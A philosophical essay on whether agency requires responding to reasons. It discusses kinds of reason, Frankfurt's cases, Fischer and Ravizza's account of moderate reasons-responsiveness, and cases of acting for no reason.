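# Reasons-responsiveness as a condition of agency, and what it is to act for a reason

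## Agents, actions and kinds of reason

In the philosophy of action, an agent is something that can act, rather than something that things merely happen to or in. The standard example is an adult human being. Philosophers disagree about whether the term also covers cats, bacteria, companies or robots, and much of the disagreement is about how agency relates to reasons. One answer is that agents differ from other things by responding to reasons, which means that they register considerations that bear on what to do and would behave differently if those considerations were different. The idea that people act in the light of reasons goes back to Plato and Aristotle. Modern discussion of it starts mostly from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which both tie acting intentionally to acting for a reason.

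The word "reason" is ambiguous, though. The reason a soufflé collapsed might be that the cook opened the oven too early. The reason she opened it might be that the recipe gave twenty minutes and, by the kitchen clock, twenty minutes had passed. Both explanations have the same form and answer a "why?" question, but only the cook treated her reason as a point in favour of what she did. If she had noticed that the clock was fast, she would have left the oven shut. The soufflé's collapse did not depend on its noticing anything, because a soufflé cannot notice things.

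Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, draws the same contrast using an explosion. If a rise in pressure caused the explosion, then the fact that the pressure rose is the reason why it occurred, in an ordinary sense of "reason". But that fact is not the explosion's reason for occurring, since the explosion, like the soufflé and unlike the cook, has no reason of its own. On Alvarez's account, causes bring things about, while reasons are facts that people cite to make sense of other facts. People can cite such reasons for natural events as well as for human actions.

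### Action and mere behaviour

Whenever a woman raises her arm, her arm goes up. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of the first fact if we subtract the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the usual reading, that some arm-risings are actions and some are not. If someone tickles a sleeper, the sleeper's arm may jerk up, but the sleeper has not raised it. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume looked for the difference in the action's cause, which they took to be a desire or an act of will. Many philosophers today take it to be an intention. Others doubt that the subtraction makes sense, because they doubt that an action is a movement with something added.

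Hiccups illustrate the difference between action and mere behaviour without requiring a theory of the will. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) classifies hiccuping as mere behaviour because it has gastric causes and nobody could reasonably claim that the person chose to hiccup for some reason. It classifies holding one's breath as an action because one could reasonably claim that the person chose to do so for a reason. A person with hiccups is still an agent, since agency is a capacity that she does not lose when her diaphragm moves involuntarily.

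Accounts differ on how much a thing must be able to do to count as an agent. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* excludes mosquitoes, because it would be unreasonable to credit a mosquito with reasoning from its hunger to biting your arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a much lower standard, the "minimal agency" of Barandiaran and colleagues. For them, an agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm, so bacteria count as agents. A thesis about all agents is therefore stronger on the lower standard, and people who argue about whether some creature "really acts" may only be applying different standards for using the word.

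### Intentional under a description

People do many things unintentionally. If someone comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, she has still alerted him, though not intentionally.

Anscombe and Davidson held that this is one event with several descriptions. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar", and an event counts as an action as long as it is intentional under at least one description. Alvin Goldman held instead that alerting the burglar may be a further action, which the intentional one generates. For most purposes the difference does not matter, since on both views she alerted the burglar, and did so only because she did something else on purpose.

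Anscombe also offered a way to find the descriptions that matter. An action is intentional where a certain question "Why?" applies to it, namely the one that asks for the agent's reason. Her example is a man moving his arm up and down. Why? He is working a pump. Why? He is pumping water. Why do that? The water is poisoned, and he is poisoning the people in the house, because he wants them dead and thinks that their deaths will bring world peace. Each answer supplies a new description under which he acts intentionally, and the series runs from means to end. Now suppose that to "Why are you pumping water?" he sincerely replied that he wasn't aware he was. The question would then have no hold, and pumping water would not be something he was doing intentionally. (Whether he must strictly *know* what he is doing is a harder matter. The reply shows only that a complete blank rules intention out.)

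Reasons also attach to actions under descriptions. The woman's reason for turning on the light may be that the hall was dark. She did not alert the burglar for any reason, although on Anscombe's and Davidson's way of counting, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event. So we need to specify which description of an action we mean before we can settle whether a person, an animal or a machine did it for a reason.

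### Three kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone notices it. The fact that a joke is funny is a normative reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass a guest is a normative reason to keep quiet. If the second reason is weightier, you ought to keep quiet, but the first is still a reason to tell the joke.

A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acts. It may or may not also be a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it. But if she is corrupt, she may impose it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. In that case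 she does what there is a normative reason to do, but she doesn't do it for that reason.

An explanatory reason is anything that explains why something happened, including causes that the agent never considered. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of someone who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains his absence, but he did not stay away in light of the fact that he was asleep. Character traits can explain actions in a similar way. Alvarez imagines Fred, who gives a lot of money to charity. His generosity may explain why he gives, but he does not see "I'm a generous man" as a consideration in favour of giving.

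When all goes well, these kinds of reason are easy to confuse, because one fact may be a reason of every kind. A case where the agent is mistaken shows the difference. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* retells an example that Bernard Williams made famous. Suppose Sam orders a gin and tonic, is served a glass of petrol and ice that looks like one, and drinks it.

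Sam drinks from a glass that he believes contains gin and tonic, but it contains petrol. On the usual way of talking, there is no normative reason for him to drink it, and the fact that it is petrol is an excellent reason not to. His motivating reason is that the glass contains gin and tonic, which is what he would say if asked. Because this is false, it can't explain why he drinks. The explanatory reason is a fact about Sam, that he believes the glass contains gin and tonic.

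Sam is thinking about the drink, not his own state of mind, so views like Davidson's early one are wrong to identify his motivating reason with his belief or the fact that he has it. People do occasionally act in light of facts about their own beliefs, but those cases are quite different. Alvarez imagines someone with the paranoid delusion that MI5 is following him. The fact that he believes this explains why he goes about incognito. It is also a normative reason for him to see a psychiatrist, and if he went for that reason, he would be motivated by a fact about his own mind. But his reason for going about incognito is that MI5 is after him.

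Philosophers still disagree about two aspects of Sam's case. The first is whether he has a normative reason to drink. "Perspectivists" hold that he does, because drinking is reasonable given the information he has. One can keep much of their view, and reserve "normative reason" for facts, by saying instead that he has a subjective reason but no objective one. The second is whether something false can be a reason at all. Alvarez says that it can't, and that Sam acts on a merely apparent reason. Jonathan Dancy and others say that Sam's reason was a false proposition, which commits them to odd-sounding sentences like "his reason was that it was gin, but it wasn't gin". This second dispute seems to matter little to what it takes to be an agent. On either account, Sam was guided by a consideration that he took to favour drinking. We can call that his motivating reason, as long as we don't infer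 that it was a good one.

Alvarez treats the three kinds of reason as roles that a single fact can fill, so they need not be three sorts of thing. For example, a drop in temperature is a reason for Alvarez to bring her tulips in. It is also the reason for which her neighbour brings in her own tulips, and the reason why Alvarez's tulips died, since she left them outside.

### The standard conception and the standard theory

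The points so far do not depend on what goes on inside an agent, but much of the literature makes claims about this. It helps to distinguish the "standard conception" of agency, which is widely shared, from the "standard theory", which usually accompanies it but has stronger commitments.

The standard conception explains agency as the capacity to act intentionally. Unintentional actions, such as alerting burglars without meaning to, count as actions because they are linked to something the agent does intentionally. On this conception, acting intentionally is also closely connected with acting for a reason. Anscombe and the early Davidson thought the two were the same thing. Most philosophers now hold only that people typically have reasons for what they do intentionally.

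Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, recalls that Davidson opened his 1963 paper by asking how a reason relates to an action when it explains the action by giving the agent's own reason. The standard theory of intentional action grew out of his answer, that the reason is a cause. Very roughly, something is an intentional action, done for reasons, if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are ones that make the action sensible from the agent's point of view, such as a desire to see the hall and a belief that the switch will light it, or, in later versions, an intention. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes, as when an intention makes someone so nervous that her hand jerks and does the intended thing by accident.

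One can consistently hold the conception and reject the theory. Some philosophers think that to explain an action is to cite the goal it served, and that having a goal does not consist in having a mental state that causes the body to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency reports that most philosophers reject this view. The theory requires mental states among the causes of Sam's drinking, but it does not require, as people sometimes suppose, that Sam's *reason* be a mental state, since his reason can be what his belief is about.

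Simple organisms pose some difficulty for the theory. Most of its defenders think that an agent needs inner states that represent the world, and it is far from clear that a bacterium has any. They can sensibly reply that the theory describes one central kind of agency and allows for more basic kinds, but this doesn't explain what the basic kinds have in common with the central one.

### The three claims

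The view that agents are things that respond to reasons contains three separate claims.

The necessity claim is that nothing is an agent unless it responds to reasons to some extent.

The goal claim is that an agent's goals serve as reasons for it to change its environment. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent is disposed to bring about or maintain.

According to the explanation claim, an agent acts for a reason when that reason best explains its behaviour, given what the agent knows, believes and aims at.

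Goals do not fit easily into the vocabulary of reasons. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry classes a goal, such as growing vegetables or becoming rich, as a motivating *factor* rather than a motivating reason, because it is not a consideration in the light of which the gardener or the investor acts. The entry acknowledges that this is partly a stipulation, and some philosophers disagree with it. Still, anyone who says that goals act as reasons has to explain in what sense they do.

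*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* makes a claim close to the explanation claim. On its account, the reasons we attribute to someone who holds her breath need not be good, but they must be reasonable to attribute to her and coherent enough to explain what she did.

Each of the three claims can stand without the other two, though people often defend them together. Someone could think that every agent must respond to reasons, but that reasons come from what is valuable and never from an agent's goals. She would accept the necessity claim and reject the goal claim. If she also followed Davidson in insisting that a reason must cause the action, she would find the explanation claim too weak, because an explanation could fit the behaviour well and still cite the wrong cause.

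Someone else might hold that agency is a bare power to start things, which a being could have and use for no reason at all, and so reject the necessity claim. He can still say that any goals an agent has are reasons for it to change things. He can also refuse to say that the agent acts *for* those reasons unless it is aware of them, which would put him at odds with the explanation claim. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, offers some support for this by arguing that one kind of purposive action occurs without any awareness of reasons.

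The explanation claim requires the fewest further commitments. It concerns only the conditions under which an agent acts for a reason, so a person can accept it and still believe that some agents, perhaps bacteria, never do so, and that the reasons other agents act on do not depend on their goals.

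## What it is to respond to reasons

The necessity claim is only as clear as the idea of responding to reasons. *Beyond 'Rationalism'* (Bridges 2023) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's definition of reason as "the capacity to recognize and respond to reasons". Someone can recognize a reason without responding to it, as when she sees clearly that she ought to go home but stays at the party. She also keeps the capacity when she isn't using it, for example while she is asleep.

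A person can respond to reasons even when they don't settle everything she does. Raz thought that reasons usually leave us with several options, none better supported than the rest, so he distinguished reason from the will, the ability to choose and perform intentional actions. Suppose a woman has equally good reasons to see a film and to go to a concert, and she picks the film. Her reasons explain why she went to the film, but not why she went there rather than to the concert. (Bridges denies that a good explanation always has to include this.) She is still responsive to reasons, because she would have skipped both if her father had fallen ill. Her responsiveness depends on how her behaviour would change if her reasons changed, and the most detailed work on that comes from the debate about free will.

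### Frankfurt's cases

Nearly everyone in that debate used to accept that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

Frankfurt's cases concern a man called Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, and we would not hold him responsible. In another, the threat would have been enough to make him act, but he acts solely on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thought that this Jones was just as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

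One can object that Jones could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. So Frankfurt replaced the threat with Black, who wants Jones to do something and waits to see what he decides. If Jones is about to decide otherwise, Black will make him do it anyway, by hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but this played no part in what he did, and it would be strange to excuse him because of it.

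Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones did have a small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that Black needs an early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation, and that Jones might or might not give that sign. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, answers that the possibility of an involuntary blush or twitch is too slight to make someone responsible who otherwise would not be. He admits that this is an appeal to intuition and not a proof, and the philosopher Carl Ginet still accepts the principle.

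Frankfurt's cases make responsiveness harder to define, even for someone who doesn't care about the principle. Jones acted for his own reasons. But if he had had excellent reasons to do something else, Black would have stepped in and Jones would have done the same thing. So if we ask only whether Jones would have behaved differently, we can't distinguish him from a puppet.

### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

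John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza address this problem in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by looking at the process that led to the act, which they call a "mechanism". In Jones's case the process is his ordinary deliberation. Black's interference would have been a different process. To find out whether the actual process was responsive, we imagine Jones deliberating as he did, but with different reasons and with Black absent. We treat physical dispositions similarly. If someone stands ready to coat a sugar cube in wax whenever it gets near water, the cube will not dissolve, but it is still soluble because of the properties it has before it is coated.

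Fischer calls the control that Jones has "guidance control" and contrasts it with "regulative control", which requires real access to alternatives. For guidance control, the process has to be responsive to reasons and has to be the person's own. A person makes it his own by coming to see that his choices affect the world and that others may fairly resent or praise him for them. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires only guidance control. They conclude that people could be responsible even if determinism were true and the past and the laws of nature fixed everything they did.

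How responsive does the process have to be? Fischer and Ravizza distinguish receptivity, which is recognising the reasons there are, from reactivity, which is choosing and acting in accordance with the reasons one recognises. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper about autism, quotes the definitions that they build from these:

- A process is strongly responsive if, were it to operate and were there sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise that reason, choose to do otherwise and do otherwise.
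- A process is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible scenario in which it operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person recognises the reason and does otherwise.

"Sufficient" has to mean strong enough that the person ought to do otherwise. If it meant only strong enough to make another option sensible, the woman at the cinema would count as failing to respond to her reasons for going to the concert.

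Three people each pay $30 to see a basketball game. Nadia's decision is strongly responsive because she would stay away whenever she had sufficient reason to, for instance if tickets cost more than she could afford or if her son was ill. Omar has an exam in the morning and knows that this is reason enough to stay in, but he goes anyway. He would have stayed in if the ticket had cost a month's rent. Pete would stay away only if the ticket cost exactly $1,000, which he would regard as a sufficient reason not to go. At $999 or $2,000 he would see nothing against going and would go, although he is no richer than Omar.

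Omar goes out the night before his exam despite having sufficient reason not to, so his decision is not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, he would not be responsible for going out, and nobody would be responsible for anything they did against their better judgement. Acting against one's better judgement is one of the most ordinary things we blame people for, so this requirement would exclude too many people from responsibility.

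Omar counts as weakly responsive to reasons, but so does Pete. Fischer had proposed in 1987 that weak responsiveness was enough for responsibility. The problem is easier to see when the act is wrong. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who would refrain from stealing only if a teenager in the café next door were reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye*. Few of us would call him responsible for stealing just because he would refrain in that one case.

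Giving him more reasons of the same sort would not help either. McKenna, in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005), takes up this point from Fischer and Ravizza and illustrates it with a woman who would withhold her help only if the other person wore a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic. She would respond in many more scenarios than he would, but her responses would be just as perverse.

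Pete's and the shoplifter's responses to reasons lack an understandable pattern. Fischer and Ravizza's final proposal, moderate responsiveness, therefore sets a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. The person must recognise reasons in a way that shows he understands how they fit together, so that if he sees $1,000 as too much to pay, he sees $2,000 as too much as well. But he need only *act* on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible scenario. Nadia easily meets this standard, and Pete doesn't. Omar meets it because he understands very well why the exam matters more than the game, and a ticket costing a month's rent would have kept him at home.

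Fischer and Ravizza suggest that we test whether a pattern is understandable by imagining an outsider interviewing the person about real and invented situations. The interviewer takes the person's own values and beliefs into account, so a rich fan who won't pay more than $5,000 would pass. The pattern must also have some minimal grounding in reality. The man who goes about incognito because he thinks MI5 is after him would fail even if his answers were consistent.

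The interview may be too easy because the interviewer supplies the considerations. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* argues that autistic people tend to reason well about imagined situations described to them, but have more trouble bringing such situations to mind unprompted. It cites an experiment by Peterson and Bowler in which participants answered a question about what would have happened if some event had not occurred. They also took a test in which they had to work out for themselves that a character in a puppet story had a false belief. Of the autistic participants who got the first question right, 44 per cent passed the second test, compared with 76 per cent of the control group. The paper infers that an autistic person could be moderately responsive without being responsible for everything he does. The experiment is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Whatever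 it shows, though, the interview doesn't test whether people think of the relevant considerations themselves. Someone might give excellent answers about when to stay at home and still not think of tomorrow's exam while buying a ticket.

### The man who would leave only for a fire

Alfred Mele doubted that reacting in one possible scenario is enough. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss his example of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, whatever his family has said or offered. He misses his daughter's wedding. But he fears raging fires even more than going out, so if his house had caught fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding.

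The man is quite able to recognise reasons, and in some possible scenario he acts on one, so he seems to meet the conditions for moderate responsiveness. But Mele finds it hard to believe that he is responsible for staying at home, since he isn't responsible for his phobia and only something as frightening as a fire would have got him out.

Fischer and Ravizza accept that the man is responsible, but they separate responsibility from blame. People can be responsible for morally neutral acts, so it doesn't follow that he is blameworthy, and they are not inclined to blame him. They call him responsible because he differs from someone whose urges are literally irresistible, or someone whose brain a scientist is controlling, and they think a theory has to mark this difference somehow.

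They also rely on the principle that "reactivity is all of a piece", meaning that a process that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. On this principle, the man's process could have reacted to the wedding, but this doesn't mean that he could have gone, all things considered. Replying to a similar worry from Derk Pereboom, Fischer grants that if determinism is true, a person who ignores an incentive could not have acted on it. For him, it is enough that the process is "keyed to" the incentive.

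But the principle is hard to believe. The fire shows that the man can walk and that a greater fear can outweigh his fear of going out, but it does not show that his wish to see his daughter married could have done so. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues from psychopathy that reactivity divides into at least two subsystems. If so, reacting to one kind of reason would be little evidence that someone could react to another.

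By 2006 Fischer had become more flexible. He was not sure what to say about the agoraphobic man and was open to Mele's suggestion of a stronger condition on reactivity. He suggested that there might be "spheres of responsiveness", with the outermost ones too remote to count towards responsibility. McKenna points out that one can strengthen the reactivity condition and still leave it weaker than the receptivity condition. This seems structurally right to me, since the condition has to include Omar and may have to exclude the agoraphobic man, but nobody in this exchange specifies where to draw the line between them.

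### Compulsion and addiction

Addiction raises the same problem. Fischer and Ravizza describe an addict who takes the drug because he knows that it is futile to resist his urge. They compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so can only be passive about where his boat goes. On their view, the addict is responsible for taking the drug only if he is responsible for having become addicted. In that case his responsibility traces back to earlier choices, as it does for someone who drinks too much and then loses control of himself. An addict whose urge is strong but resistible is in the same position as the agoraphobic man.

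But strictly irresistible urges may be rare. Mele observes that even in extreme cases we can usually think of some reason that would have made the person act differently. If we sort addicts into those who can react to reasons and those who can't, nearly all will end up in the first group, including people whom hardly anything would stop. We learn more if we treat compulsion as reduced responsiveness and ask how drastic a reason it would take to stop someone. One addict would put off a dose for a job interview, and another would do so only at gunpoint. Fischer and Ravizza themselves suggest that such differences could help determine how much someone is to blame.

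Compulsion also tends to make a person unresponsive to only some reasons. A man who can't refuse a drug may still compare prices, avoid the street where the police are and wait until his children are asleep. He responds to reasons about how and when to take the drug, but not to reasons against taking it, whereas a hiccup doesn't respond to reasons at all.

### The person or the process

Ginet proposed that we describe the person, rather than a process inside her, as responding to reasons, which is the more natural way to speak. On his version, an agent is responsive if, as he actually was at the time, he would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons. Jones had all the dispositions of a responsive person, and would have lost them only if Black had intervened, which Black never did. McKenna has since also defended an agent-based version.

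It is attractive partly because it seems to avoid an awkward question about processes. To apply Fischer and Ravizza's test, we hold the process fixed and vary the reasons, so we need to know what counts as the same process. Suppose we describe Omar's process as "deliberation". That includes his deliberation on calm days, so the process will look very responsive. If we describe it instead as "deliberation by someone who is desperate to see the game", it will look much less responsive. The agoraphobic man's case is worse, because the verdict itself may depend on the description. If running from a fire is a different process from the one that keeps him indoors, we have no evidence that the actual process is reactive. If it is the same process, he passes the test. Without a principled way to choose between descriptions, we can always pick the one that gives the verdict we already wanted.

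McKenna has suggested that standards of sameness could come from how morally competent people interpret each other's actions. This may work for people, whose deliberation is familiar to us. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, raises the same difficulty for artificial systems, where it is unclear how to identify the mechanisms behind an action or tell whether they are appropriately sensitive to reasons. He looks for evidence in the system's behaviour instead.

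Fischer doubts that Ginet's version escapes the problem. We still have to tell the actual agent apart from the altered agent of the imagined scenarios, which means deciding which of his features to hold fixed. If we hold fixed how frightened the agoraphobic man is of going out, it is hard to say what he would do in a situation that would change his fear. If we don't, we may be describing a different state of mind from the one he was in.

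A more radical solution is to stop defining responsiveness by what would happen in other scenarios. Sartorio (2018), in *Replies to critics*, defends the view that freedom depends only on the actual causes of what we do, and allows that these can include absences of reasons. On such a view, Nadia goes to the game partly because her son is not ill and the ticket is not expensive. The definition then doesn't need other scenarios, although we may still have to imagine some to find out which absences made a difference.

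### Agency rather than responsibility

These are all conditions for being responsible for a particular act. Whether something is an agent at all depends on what it can do in general. Pete's trips to basketball games may come from a bizarre process, but he is an agent because he responds to ordinary reasons when he crosses the road or buys lunch. The agoraphobic man and the addict are agents too. The agent-based version therefore seems better suited to deciding whether something is an agent, even if its problems with responsibility remain.

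The reasons also need not be moral. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, requires only that an agent interact with its environment in a systematic way and have some capacity for representation and motivation. A *moral* agent must also be able to respond adequately to moral reasons and be generally responsible for what it does. A fox that gives up on a henhouse when it hears a dog has responded to a good reason to leave, even if it can't respond to moral reasons. The fox also doesn't need to see itself as a fair target of resentment, so we can drop Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the agent's own in that sense.

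It is less clear how much lower the threshold should be. A fox can't tell us its reasons, but we could watch whether it also keeps away from larger dogs and whether it takes greater risks when it is hungrier. A fox that fled from one particular dog and ignored all the others, however dangerous, would look more like Pete. We can therefore require some pattern in an animal's responses without requiring the animal to explain it. Some philosophers require very little, and Fleig-Goldstein mentions an account on which even a thermostat is an agent in a minimal sense.

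If the threshold for responding to reasons is low, we need to distinguish responding to a fact that is a reason from responding to it *because* it is a reason. Suppose that Ines and Tom each pour away some milk that smells sour. The smell is a reason to pour it away, since it indicates that the milk has gone off. Ines does it because the smell disgusts her, and Tom does it because he expects that the milk would make him ill. If each is then given a glass of kefir, which they know is harmless although it smells sour, Ines pours it away and Tom drinks it. They behave the same way with ordinary milk, so we can tell them apart only in cases where the sour smell doesn't indicate that the drink has gone off.

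The distinction also helps to explain what is wrong with Pete. A price of $1,000 is a sufficient reason for someone with his income to stay at home, and he would respond to it. But if he responded to it because it was too much to pay, he would respond to $2,000 as well. An understandable pattern of responses is therefore some evidence that a person responds to reasons because they are reasons. It is not conclusive, because disgust at sour smells can also produce a sensible pattern if sour things are usually bad for you. Tom's behaviour depends on what the smell indicates about the milk, even if he never thinks of the smell as "a reason".

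## The argument that agency requires responding to reasons

According to the necessity claim, Pete, with his odd attitude to ticket prices, would not be an agent if he responded to no reasons at all. The main argument for this claim builds on the standard conception of agency as the capacity to act intentionally:

1. An agent is something capable of action.
2. Anything capable of action is capable of intentional action.
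3. Those who act intentionally at least typically do so for reasons.
4. Nothing can act for a reason unless its behaviour is sensitive to reasons.
5. Therefore, an agent responds to reasons to some extent.

The first premise is nearly a definition, but it requires a narrow sense of "action". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency describes a very broad sense in which one thing acts on another whenever it affects it, which makes agency almost everywhere. Fire acts on a log in this sense. The encyclopedia's entry on action notes that ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not, and the argument uses this narrower sense.

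The word "typically" leaves a gap in the argument. Birds typically fly, but penguins can't. Similarly, people might do most intentional things for reasons while some other creature acts intentionally but never for a reason. To close the gap, the third premise has to be that anything that can act intentionally can also act for a reason.

### Acting for no reason

According to Anscombe's *Intention*, a person can act intentionally without acting for a reason. Suppose a woman doodles on the agenda during a meeting and, when a colleague asks her why, truthfully answers "No particular reason". Anscombe holds that the question "Why?" still applies to what she is doing, so the doodling is intentional. She thinks "no reason" is a perfectly good answer to "Why?", just as "None" is a perfectly good answer when a man is asked how much money he has in his pocket. The question "Why?" does not apply to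 the jerk that a person's body sometimes gives as she falls asleep, because she didn't do it intentionally, even if she knows that she jerked.

Philosophers often credit Anscombe with the view that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are the same thing. Singh argues in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that her remarks about "no reason" rule out this interpretation. On his reading, she thought that we must act intentionally to act for a reason, but that we can act intentionally for no reason. He acknowledges that others may read her differently.

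O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, rejects the comparison with money. "How much?" does not presuppose that there is any money, and "none" gives the amount. But "Why are you raising your hand?", as we normally use it, presupposes that you have a reason. If you answer "No reason", you are correcting the question, as you would be if you answered "Why did you steal the tarts?" with "I didn't". O'Brien concludes that Anscombe's question does not apply to every intentional action. This matters for Anscombe's account of intention but less here, since both accept that people sometimes act intentionally for no reason.

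People who doodle often have a reason, such as relieving boredom, and one might reply that this doodler must have had one too. But O'Brien describes someone who drums her fingers very idly, without seeing much appeal in it. If we insist that she too has a reason, although she can't name it and nobody else could discover it, then no possible case could count as a counterexample to the premise.

Actions done from strong emotion are another kind of case. Rosalind Hursthouse (1991) described "arational actions", such as gouging out the eyes in someone's photograph from hatred, or jumping for joy. Bloom lists her conditions in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*: the action is intentional, the agent does not do it for a reason, and she would not have done it unless she was in the grip of an emotion. A woman who gouges out the eyes in a photograph knows what she is doing, but she need not believe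 that it will hurt the person in the picture or that she will feel better for it.

Defenders of Davidson's model reply that even here she has a desire to gouge out the eyes and a belief that she can do it by pushing the scissors through the paper. Scarantino and Nielsen, in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, reject this defence and argue that such pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. Even if she has this desire and belief, they give her a reason to push the scissors only if she is going to gouge out the eyes, and they don't tell us what reason she saw for doing that.

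In the third kind of case, you find while reading that you have been running your tongue along your teeth. Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *The Will*, calls such movements "sub-intentional" actions. You had no reason to move your tongue and weren't aware of moving it, so it is hard to find any description under which you did it intentionally. Anscombe and Davidson would have to say that it was not an action. But you can stop it as soon as you notice it, which you can't do with a hiccup. If O'Shaughnessy is right to call it an action, then some actions are not intentional under any description.

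### The reply from capacities

None of these cases refutes the necessity claim, because it requires only that agents be able to respond to reasons, not that they do so in every action. The doodler would put down her pen if the fire alarm rang. You would keep your tongue still if a dentist asked you to. The woman with the scissors might stop if she noticed that her son was in the photograph too. Each of these agents has this ability, whether or not they had a reason for what they did.

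O'Brien's explanation of why we ask people for reasons supports this reply. Adult humans can weigh what is true, prudent and right in sophisticated ways, and they live among people who expect things of them, so they usually act only when something recommends the action to them. Drumming one's fingers for no reason is unusual for an agent of this kind, but it is not defective as an intentional action.

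The same explanation also raises a problem for the argument. If people usually act for reasons because they have these sophisticated capacities, then a creature without them, like the penguin in the earlier comparison, might act intentionally but never for a reason. To rule out such a creature, we need some reason to think that nothing could act intentionally but only ever idly.

One such reason is that idle actions usually involve doing one thing in order to do another. The doodler presses harder when her pen starts to run dry, and turns the page over when she runs out of space. She has no reason to doodle, but she has a reason to press harder, since the pen won't mark the paper otherwise. Similarly, the woman who attacks the photograph picks up the scissors because they are sharp. It is hard to imagine a creature that could doodle but couldn't do anything to help itself doodle. This argument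 doesn't cover a creature that only ever made single movements, with no means to choose between and nothing to adjust, but it's unclear why we should say that such a creature acts intentionally rather than twitches.

Some philosophers think of agency as a bare power to start things, and would say that a being acts because it starts its movements itself. According to the encyclopedia's entry on agency, they allow that reasons may influence an agent strongly, even decisively, but deny that agency consists in being moved by reasons. A being that had this power but never responded to a reason would be a counterexample to the claim that agency requires responding to reasons.

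It is hard to say what the power amounts to in a being that never responds to reasons. A radium atom also does something unprompted when it decays, and nobody thinks it is an agent. Defenders of the power can answer that in our case the agent causes the action, whereas the atom's decay just occurs. But critics complain that this does not explain what an agent's control over her action consists in. The complaint is particularly serious here because we can usually point to how people adjust what they do as circumstances change, which we can't do for a being that never responds to reasons.

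### Why acting for a reason takes sensitivity

Cases where someone's reason causes the right movement by accident give some support to the premise that nothing can act for a reason unless its behaviour is sensitive to reasons. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The thought of letting go unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens. He had what he took to be a reason to let go, and it caused his hands to open, but he didn't let go for that reason.

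Several philosophers think the climber lacks sensitivity to reasons. If he had been letting go on purpose, he would have pulled his hands away harder when the rope turned out to be sticky. If he had realised that the rope was also fastened to his hips, he would have seen that opening his hands was not enough. His trembling hands would have moved the same way in either case.

This does not commit us to the view that reasons are causes, and some philosophers who reject that view use similar tests. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is healthy and delicious. She would have eaten it even if it had been tasteless, but not if it had been unhealthy. This suggests that she ate it for her health.

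We shouldn't require too much sensitivity on each occasion, though. Mary might eat the asparagus for her health, even if she would have eaten it for the taste had it been unhealthy. Health is still her reason, although she had another that would have been enough. The premise requires only that she be sensitive to reasons in general, which she is.

People can also act on merely apparent reasons. Sam, who drank petrol because he took it for gin and tonic, was sensitive to how the drink looked to him. So the argument shows at most that agents respond to what they *take* to count in favour of something. A man who was always wrong about everything around him would still seem to be acting when he fled from imaginary enemies. To conclude that every agent responds to real reasons, we would have to show that nobody can be that wrong and still have beliefs and aims, and the argument above doesn't address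 this.

### Frankfurt's spider

The premise that anything capable of action is capable of intentional action faces a different sort of counterexample. In *The problem of action* (1978), Frankfurt compares a spider walking across the ground with a spider whose legs move in much the same pattern because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. The spider moves its legs only when it is walking.

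*Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the claim that spiders' lives contain the same contrast between actions and mere happenings as human lives do. But spiders don't have intentions or deliberate about what to do, so intention can't explain the contrast in spiders. Since the contrast is the same in humans, intention can't explain it in humans either.

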